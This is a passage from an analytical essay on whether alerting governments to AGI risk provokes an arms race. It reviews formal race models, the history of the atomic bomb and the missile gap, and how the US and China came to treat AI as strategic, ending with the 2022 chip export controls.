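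Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share what they knew when capability and enmity were both low, and to keep it secret when either was high. They admitted that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, mentions a related hazard, that teams may adopt a culture of secrecy if people widely learn that ignorance is safest. The entry separately warns of the danger when public leaders and intellectuals describe AI as a winner-take-all contest. That danger is much closer to the fear that alerting governments would start a race, but Armstrong and colleagues' model does not cover it.

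### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, but real research depends partly on luck. In 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) posted a draft by three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which adds luck to the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager published a revised version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), in which the competitors are two states.

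They kept the score, capability minus safety, but made it change only the odds. If the first state's score is higher by d, its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anybody does. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 62% of the time if m is 5 and about 88% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, and the model turns back into the one from 2013.

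Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners is then more likely to win. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Seeing a wide gap calms states more than seeing a narrow one tempts them to cut corners, unless small advantages decide the race.

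Whether a race to AGI would be decisive depends on how well people understand how to build it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares two cases. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, the best-equipped team has a reliable advantage, and it is safer for teams to hide their progress. If someone still has to find an unknown idea, a team that is behind may get lucky, and openness is likely to be safer.

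Scientists working on the atomic bomb moved from wide uncertainty about what it required towards agreement. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. As the estimates converged, the American government greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that believing hype about fast and certain progress could raise the risk needlessly. This gives some support to the fear of a race, since states in the model take the least care when they believe that AGI is near and that the way to build it is known. An adviser who encourages that belief does more harm than one who tells officials that AGI is possible but that nobody knows how to build it.

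The published paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, the race becomes riskier, partly because losers tend to be the weaker and less careful side. Each state also has less reason to be careful, since its own precautions only partly protect it. This version of the model seems more realistic for AI, since the second-best system could still do a lot of damage.

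Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans could see that they had a close rival and hurried their own delayed programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases hardly test the model, because there is only one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge, and South Africa, which is meant to show a narrow gap, was far behind the superpowers.

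### What a warning would change

Both models begin with competitors who are already racing and know what the prize is worth, but don't know who is good at building AI. A defence minister who hears for the first time that AGI could decide the balance of power learns what the prize is worth. The finding that ignorance is safest therefore applies to publishing a laboratory's test results, but not to briefing that minister.

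Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They take each state's budget, and therefore its decision to enter the race, as given. They note that a state free to choose might do best to stay out, and that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. They defend the fixed budgets by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to greatly increase its military spending. But their own examples count against this. The Manhattan Project had reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and NASA took more than 4% of the federal budget in the mid-1960s. The fear of a race is largely about spending increases like these.

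The models can still help work out what would happen if a warning changed the number of teams, their resources or their hostility. An alarmed government that started its own project alongside the existing companies would add a team. In the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. But a government could also merge the companies into one project, and Armstrong and colleagues thought mergers were the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. So a national AGI project might make the race safer at first, then more dangerous if a rival state started its own in response.

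Extra government money for the leading team widens its lead and lets it be more careful, while money for the follower narrows the lead. In the worked example, a crash programme that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. The country that thinks it is behind has the strongest motive for such a programme.

A warning would most directly affect hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because the states are old rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would badly hurt the loser. American officials already see China as a rival, but one who thinks of AI as just another industry would have a new reason to fear losing after learning that it could give China a decisive strategic advantage. If that raised e from 0.5 to 1 in the race with a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 60%.

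The official also learns from the same warning that AGI could cause a catastrophe, and this lowers enmity, or e. In these models, e is the harm a state suffers if its rival wins instead of itself, divided by the harm it suffers if there is a disaster instead of a victory. Fear of the rival raises the numerator and fear of AI raises the denominator. If an official came to think that both harms were twice as large, e would stay the same and the official would take no more risks. The model therefore supports the fear of a race only if officials take in more of the message about power than of the message about danger, as the group at West Point did.

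### States that can choose not to race

Later models make the decision to race part of the game. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the 2013 model leaves out what motivates the players to invest. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first looks larger than the added risk. If the risk looks larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so it does not cover the case where neither does.

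Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do allow for that. Their two states can pause or race towards superintelligence, and they put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of experts. What matters most is how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be:

- If both think it would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does.
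- If they are somewhat less afraid, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- If they care less about catastrophe than about losing, they race, especially when they are nearly level.
- In some unequal contests the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Confidence that superintelligence is possible makes racing more attractive in this model too, but fear of losing control makes it less attractive, and a warning can spread that fear. At the opposite extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that states which see coming second as an infinite loss will rationally dismantle their safeguards to go faster.

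In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the lesson about secrecy. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms are exposed to disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race, and when it is high enough, they cannot race for ever. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

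Restraint is harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others, so knowing that a rival is close only adds to the temptation to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can watch and respond to each other, and openness about capabilities makes it easier for both to slow down.

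## The atomic bomb and the missile gap as precedents

Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt did far less to start the Manhattan Project than the usual story of the atomic bomb suggests. That story closely fits the fear of a race, and the events in it all happened. A physicist realised that such a bomb might be possible and tried to keep the idea quiet. When that failed, he got Einstein to warn Roosevelt, the United States launched the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

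### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

Leo Szilárd was a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London. In the autumn of 1933 he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the time, had called atomic power "moonshine". This irritated Szilárd, who soon realised that if one neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. Such a chain reaction could release enough energy for a bomb. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and gave it to the British navy in 1936 to keep it secret, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

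Szilárd also used the patent to attract the government's attention. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said Szilárd hoped British officials would examine the idea and pay for research. So Szilárd wanted to tell one government and hide the idea from others. This approach would not help someone who thinks any government that hears about AGI will start a race. British officials were not interested. Nobody yet knew of a reaction that would work, and Wellerstein thinks it was fair at the time to see Szilárd as something of a crank.

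That changed when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. Within about a week of the news getting out, three physicists besides Szilárd had thought of a chain reaction, including Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Szilárd asked him to keep quiet about it. But he later agreed to hold back a paper after Szilárd and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted him.

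Szilárd also had to persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was the only other one doing the same kind of experiment. In March 1939 the French published their finding that splitting uranium released neutrons, though they had not yet measured how many. Szilárd and his friends then proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan.

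Joliot-Curie and his colleagues cabled back on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. In a letter later that month, he agreed with the principle but added that a pact would have to include every laboratory likely to study the question. Weart lists three other motives: the French believed in open science, doubted that others would keep the pact, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb.

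Physicists in Paris published the number of neutrons released in fission on 22 April 1939. A week later German scientists and officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilárd, says that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Withholding the result might have gained little time, because the idea of a chain reaction was already so obvious, although few laboratories could have made the measurement. Either way, ordinary published science alerted these governments without a separate warning, because their own physicists could read it and explain it to them.

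Szilárd had more success in hiding technical details. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. The Germans got this measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Publication might not have helped the Germans, though, since they seem not to have noticed when Soviet scientists published the right answer in 1940.

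### From the Einstein letter to the Manhattan Project

Physicists had approached the American government before Einstein's letter. In March 1939 George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, telephoned the Navy and arranged for officials to meet Fermi. The officials expressed interest and asked Pegram's group to keep them informed, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the project.

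Szilárd and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August, and an adviser, Alexander Sachs, raised the matter with the president that autumn. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards, with one army and one navy officer. The committee paid for experiments to test whether a bomb or a reactor was feasible. Ord found that the American programme spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the next three.

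Grace concluded that the letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter changed the date of the bomb at all, though he admits this is speculative. He suspects that another part of the government would have set up a similar committee anyway, since the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission.

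The push came from Britain, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in February 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. They wrote to the British government in secret, arguing that if Germany had the bomb, the best reply would be to threaten it with another. The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the committee because they were refugees, but its chairman made them consultants.

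In July 1941 the MAUD committee reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that a plant able to supply ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The British thought this was too hard for Britain in wartime but not for the United States. They sent the report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He explained the results to the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both pressed the case in Washington. The people they won over included Vannevar Bush, who ran much of the government's wartime research. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war. Bush also asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) to review the question, partly to check the British results,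 according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The committee reported in November that atomic explosives might dominate warfare within a few years. By late 1942 the Army had taken over and work on producing a bomb had begun.

Ord names Bush among the people who held the programme back, while Wellerstein thinks Bush did more than anyone else to get it started. Both can be right if the British report changed his mind. Bush needed a credible estimate that the bomb could be built during the war, which the first warning hadn't included.

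The British estimate of the cost was far too low. The American plants for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times as much as predicted. When Bush asked for a full production project in late 1942, he expected it to cost $400 million, about a fifth of the eventual total. An accurate figure in 1941 might have deterred the Americans.

In 1939, as a world war was beginning, Einstein warned Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee. This counts against the fear that alerting governments to AGI would start a race. If AGI followed the same pattern, an early warning from AI-risk researchers would do much less to start a crash programme than a costed plan from people who seemed able to carry it out. Companies building AI are more likely than their critics to have such a plan.

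At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and used, by the usual estimate, 0.4% of American GDP. Ord gives the share as 0.05% in one place, but this seems to be a slip. He also writes that the whole programme cost about 0.75% of a year's GDP and that 51% of the money was spent in 1944, which makes just under 0.4% for that year. The total cost was large for a scientific project but equal to only nine days of American war spending. A peacetime government would have found it much harder to justify.

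### Governments that knew and did not sprint

All five major powers in the Second World War had nuclear programmes, but only the United States fully committed to one. Japan had about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939, gave it much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and still had only about 20 scientists on it two years later. Britain did excellent theoretical work but could not afford the factories, and in effect merged its programme with the American one.

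Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) explains that its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The country also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. A government that expected AGI soon and had money to spare would have less reason to raise these practical objections. But Germany's leaders had heard about the bomb and wanted powerful weapons, and they still didn't try very hard to build it.

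The Americans did not find this out for years. Ord is puzzled by how little they spied on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. In 1943 some of the leading American scientists worried that Germany might already have reactors and use radioactive material to poison Allied food. They began theoretical work on a similar weapon, and stopped once further analysis made a German attack seem unlikely. Ignorance of a rival's strength makes each team more careful in the 2013 model of AI races, but in this case it led the Americans to consider a new kind of weapon.

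In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, could have known as much as he did. By then they had spent years on the bomb and had nearly finished it.

### What the Soviets learned from silence

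American secrecy did alert the Soviets. Ord writes that in 1940 they concluded the United States must be working on a bomb, because well-known physicists and chemists had stopped publishing in the journals. At that point the Americans were still only studying whether a bomb was feasible. In the best-known version of the story, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge work on a bomb.

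By then Stalin's government had better sources. In September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, perhaps before American scientists had seen it. By early 1942 several spies had reported that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on the bomb. The Soviets expanded their programme that year, and again as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. The gap in the journals was a clue, but it probably didn't start the Soviet programme or even speed it up much.

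A smaller case shows more clearly how hiding something can draw attention to it. The first printing of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products stop a chain reaction. The Army had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the next printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

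These cases are more relevant to laboratories that go quiet than to people who never speak to officials. A rival could notice a sudden silence from the leading AI laboratories, but would have had no sign that a researcher in 2012 had decided not to brief a government about AGI.

### Safety and control

The American scientists did check whether an atomic bomb could burn the whole planet. In 1942 Teller noticed that the explosion might be hot enough to set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, took this seriously and reported it to his superior. Calculations soon convinced the team, including Teller, that such a reaction could not happen.

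The scientists developing the atomic bomb checked whether it could ignite the atmosphere, even though they were racing Germany. But secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to succeed. Ord doubts that the check was good enough. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory predicted the power of a hydrogen bomb and were wrong by a factor of three, because they had assumed that one of its ingredients would do nothing. An error of that size in the 1942 calculation might have been fatal.

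The scientists had little say over what the government did with the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarises a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of how Szilárd and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to influence government policy on it. In 1944 Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviets about the project before anyone used the weapon. Roosevelt seemed to agree, but Churchill refused. Soon afterwards the two leaders resolved to keep the project secret, go on developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb and to consider the risk of an arms race, but it never reached him.

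These events support one part of the race fear. Some of the most respected scientists of the time told the leaders about both the weapon and the arms race it might cause, and the leaders cared more about keeping their lead than about preventing the race. But Bohr's warning in 1944 did not make them want the bomb, because they had been building it for years. He also risked little by speaking, since the Soviets already knew about the project from their spies.

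### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower by a panel of outside experts, claimed that the United States was falling behind in missiles. In the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. With that many, a surprise attack could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own missiles.

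In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate showed that the forecasts were wrong. Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst whose memoir Belfield draws on, recalled that it listed four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages", but he had decided in 1958 against building them in large numbers. Belfield guesses that the American sprint brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years. Few people learned of the new estimate at first, because it was classified above top secret, and the sprint did not slow down when the truth came out.

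American officials already understood the value of missiles in 1957, so the episode is weak evidence about whether warnings start races. It is better evidence for Belfield's worry that experts who sincerely believe a rival is ahead will push their country into a sprint. *Are you really in a race?* mentions a similar mistake from earlier in the decade. The United States built more than 2,500 bombers while its intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds. The Soviets made only 93 of their main model, and those could not reach the continental United States.

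The objection that Belfield selected his cases is partly fair, since American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, expecting it to take a decade. Belfield suspected that overestimating a rival was more common, partly because armed forces and weapons makers can use the fear of one to get money.

The fear of Germany was also much more reasonable than the fear of Soviet missiles. Ord notes that the German government took the bomb seriously earlier than the American one did, and that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 German scientists got a reactor experiment to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But Germany was short of scientists because the Nazis had driven so many of them out. Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to make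 sure Hitler was not the only one with the bomb, even though it probably made a German bomb somewhat more likely.

Belfield's advice to check whether a rival is really sprinting still applies. Others have drawn a more warlike lesson from the same history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in 2024 to argue for a government AGI project.

### Where the comparison misleads

Ord warned against treating the atomic bomb as a guide to what would happen with AI. The bomb was a weapon from the start, and governments built it during a total war. In 1939 there was no nuclear industry for them to learn from or leave the work to. The historian Adam Tooze made a similar point in a 2026 column for Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"). He wrote that AI, for all its effects on world politics, came out of the private sector and the business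 of search engines and advertising.

This difference matters for the race fear because a government can gain a great deal from AI without running its own project. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, also thinks such analogies are too comforting, because people who compare AI to the nuclear arms race know that the world survived the Cold War and may tacitly assume that it will survive AI too.

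*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One of its examples compares an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, with the heads of AI companies, who also make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful to the extent that it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear strike kills people directly, while an AI company releases a product to the public, a step with no nuclear equivalent, and the harm comes later, when some users misuse it. Gibbons wants the American government to have the time and space to deal with the many threats that advanced AI could pose.

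## How governments came to treat AI as strategic before 2023

In 2016 AI-risk researchers told the American government about superintelligence, and it decided that the subject should have little effect on its policy. That May, the White House science office announced workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the replies. Bostrom proposed four research topics, including how to ensure people could halt an AI system in an emergency. Researchers from MIRI and OpenAI also wrote about keeping very capable systems under control.

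At least one respondent also mentioned the potential economic gains. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, told the officials that the mathematician I. J. Good had once tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good used the economist John Maynard Keynes as a benchmark for productive brainpower and cited an estimate that Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy. Other respondents wanted the government to ignore such ideas. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and school debating clubs.

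The White House report of October 2016 describes an intelligence explosion and the possibility that people could lose control of their future. But the committee behind it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. Asked about AI risk and Bostrom's book, President Obama said he had spoken to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about the risk. He thought it prudent to look for signs that general intelligence was coming, but he had told his national security team to worry about nearer threats.

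This is much better evidence than the conversation at West Point, because these officials advised a president and had heard from the researchers directly. They did not start a crash programme or seem very alarmed. However, the researchers were mostly asking for technical work on safety, and a letter about how to interrupt an algorithm is very different from a memo on how AGI could let one country dominate the others.

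### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go originated in China, where the match had a huge audience. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The Chinese authorities reportedly stopped broadcasters from showing that match live. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

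Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the New York Times that month that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". If they were right, AlphaGo did more to alert Beijing than any essay about AI risk had. DeepMind's founders had wanted to build AGI from the start, but AlphaGo could only play Go, and people could be impressed by it without knowing any theory of superintelligence.

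The Chinese government's interest in AI predated AlphaGo's victories. China published an AI plan in May 2016, a year before its better-known 2017 plan and two months after Lee Sedol's defeat. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, shows that it was meant to carry out 2015 guidance on using the internet across the economy. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes the commercial excitement at the time, when investors' schedules were full of meetings with chatbot start-ups and advertisements on the Shanghai metro offered English lessons taught by AI. The AlphaGo matches probably helped turn an existing economic policy into a national strategy,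 though the evidence is mostly their timing and the recollections of a few well-placed people.

China's State Council justified its 2017 AI plan by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and stating that the major developed countries were already treating it as a strategy for national competitiveness and security (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). By then the Obama White House had published its AI report and an accompanying research strategy. Officials in Beijing may therefore have paid more attention to the existence of a US AI policy than to anything US officials had heard about superintelligence.

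The plan's best-known goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it concerns the economy. It set 2030 targets of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and 10 trillion for related industries, and it covered applications from farming to elderly care. The State Council also wanted AI for social control, so that officials could detect changes in the public's thinking and mood in time to keep society stable. It wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment as well.

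AGI is almost absent from the Chinese State Council's AI plan. The usual Chinese term for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, occurs once in the original, in a box of research topics that includes mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI. DigiChina translated the term as "common AI", so someone searching the English version for AGI would not find it. Elsewhere the State Council called for systems that combine people and machines and whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It wanted major breakthroughs in this field by 2030, but it wanted the same in several other fields, such as swarm intelligence, in which many people or machines solve problems together. The State Council did not argue anywhere in the plan that the first country to build human-level AI would gain power over the rest.

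The State Council announced a large state research project on basic theory and shared technologies, but it left companies to choose their technical approaches and take the lead in making products, so the plan did not describe a Manhattan Project. It also addressed dangers, saying that AI had to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and that China would work with other countries on common problems including "robot alienation", apparently the possibility of robots turning against people. In the near term, the State Council was mainly worried about jobs.

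Chinese leaders could learn about AI from their own scientists. In 2018 Tan, a professor of computer vision and pattern recognition, gave the legislature's standing committee a lecture on AI and its effects on society (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Officials with access to such scientists had little need for foreign philosophers to tell them that AI was important.

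On 1 September 2017, six weeks after the Chinese plan came out, Vladimir Putin said in a talk to Russian pupils for the first day of school that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He was speaking of AI in general and did not mention AGI, though the remark sounds like a belief in decisive strategic advantage, and people have quoted it ever since as proof that the race had begun. He added that he would not like anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. Later that month he visited the Russian technology company Yandex and asked its head when AI would "eat us". It is unclear where he got either idea. Russia published a national AI strategy two years later, but its government's spending on AI never matched the importance Putin had given it.

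### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in a 2018 defence bill, did more than any other American body to present AI as a contest with China. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. His deputy, Robert Work, had promoted AI and autonomous weapons as deputy secretary of defence.

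NSCAI's *Final Report* also lists as members Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI people from Microsoft and Google. These commissioners knew the technology well, and their companies stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

Schmidt and Work gave their own warning, that the United States could fall behind. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, urged the government to spend billions of dollars and declared that the United States "must win the AI competition". In a draft published that January, NSCAI (2021) judged that China was already America's equal in some areas and could overtake it within ten years. The draft cited an article by Schmidt and the political scientist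 Graham Allison as its source for China's present strength.

The commission cited the English translation of China's 2017 plan as evidence of China's intentions. Beijing had justified that plan by pointing to the strategies of developed countries, and the Americans were now using it to justify their own. This is close to the fourth step of the feared race, where each state responds to its rivals, except that neither government was talking about AGI.

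The draft discusses AGI in about a paragraph, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commissioners thought that more general AI would have an enormous impact on the economy, society and security, but that the necessary breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They thought the United States should still study the subject and work towards more human-like systems as a long-term goal. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, keeps the heading and, like the draft, begins by stressing how narrow existing systems were compared with people.

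In the footnotes to this passage, the commission cited two popular web articles to show that anyone was pursuing more general AI, one on the "top 4" companies in the race to AGI and the other on nine companies doing exceptional work on it. It cited no research on AI risk there, although at least two commissioners knew that subject well. Jason Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had organised a study of the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. If they urged their colleagues to take AGI more seriously, it had little effect on the passage.

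The commission did not ask for a national AGI project either. It wanted most AI progress to stay with companies and universities, but thought that even large firms could not match the resources of the Chinese state without government help. It recommended "targeted tools like export controls" for the industries most important to security, but opposed cutting all technology ties with China because American research and business benefited from some of them.

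### AGI in plain sight

By 2021 companies had been open about building AGI for years. DeepMind had pursued it since 2010. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI set out its principles for building AGI and said it was concerned that the last stage of development might become a race without time for safety precautions. In 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI to help it build AGI. No major government required these companies to get a licence, let alone tried to take them over, as Tomasik had predicted the American military eventually would.

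Some people who worried about AI risk found this baffling. The authorities would investigate a company that announced plans for a private nuclear arsenal, yet they treated companies planning something that might be just as powerful like any other promising technology firms. Officials could not easily have missed the subject, since *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller and both Musk and Bill Gates had spoken publicly about the risks.

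The most likely explanation is that governments did not believe the companies. Firms often make grand promises, and officials had learned to discount them. SpaceX intended to settle Mars, cryptocurrency enthusiasts expected to replace national currencies, and fusion companies had long promised cheap energy. Governments dealt with the parts of these plans that already affected them, such as rocket launches and tax evasion, and left the rest alone. They treated AI in much the same way, dealing with face recognition and military drones, which already existed, but not with AGI, which was still a goal in company mission statements.

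Silence from AI-risk researchers cannot be what kept governments from racing to AGI before 2023, because the idea was already public and the companies trying to build it said so openly. This weakens the case for having kept quiet, but it doesn't show that a warning would have been harmless if officials had believed it. Governments, especially the American one, can quickly go from ignoring a subject to being preoccupied with it.

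### CSET and the chip export controls

AI-risk researchers and their funders took part in the rivalry with China before 2023, mainly through Matheny's think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky had made AI risk a priority, funded it with $55 million, its largest AI grant at the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the grant and had earlier run MIRI, said in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* that Open Philanthropy had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy" in Washington over the previous couple of years. So officials were already interested in AI, and the grant paid for work to answer their questions.

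Muehlhauser does not seem to have wanted an arms race. He cited *Technology Roulette*, an essay by the security consultant Richard Danzig, as a reason for concern. Danzig argued that seeking superiority in a technology like AI does not necessarily make a country safer, because it also increases the risk of accidents and misunderstandings. But a think tank that wants officials to listen has to help with the problems they already have, and in Washington in 2019 many of those concerned China. NSCAI used CSET's work on where foreign students chose to study and on private investment in AI, both ordinary subjects for a study of national competitiveness.

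CSET's most consequential work was on chips. China could not make the most advanced chips without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET, argued that those countries should restrict exports of the machines so that China would have to keep buying its chips abroad. Flynn had come from the AI governance group at Bostrom's institute. In 2021 Khan and another CSET researcher, Tarun Chhabra, joined the staff of President Biden's National Security Council, and Matheny also went to work at the White House.

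On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued the first chip export controls aimed at China's AI industry as a whole. Exporters needed a licence to sell China chips that combined very fast computing with fast connections to other chips, and the department would usually refuse it. This covered Nvidia's A100, which AI companies used in large numbers to train their biggest models. The rule also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make such chips. Later rules extended these limits.

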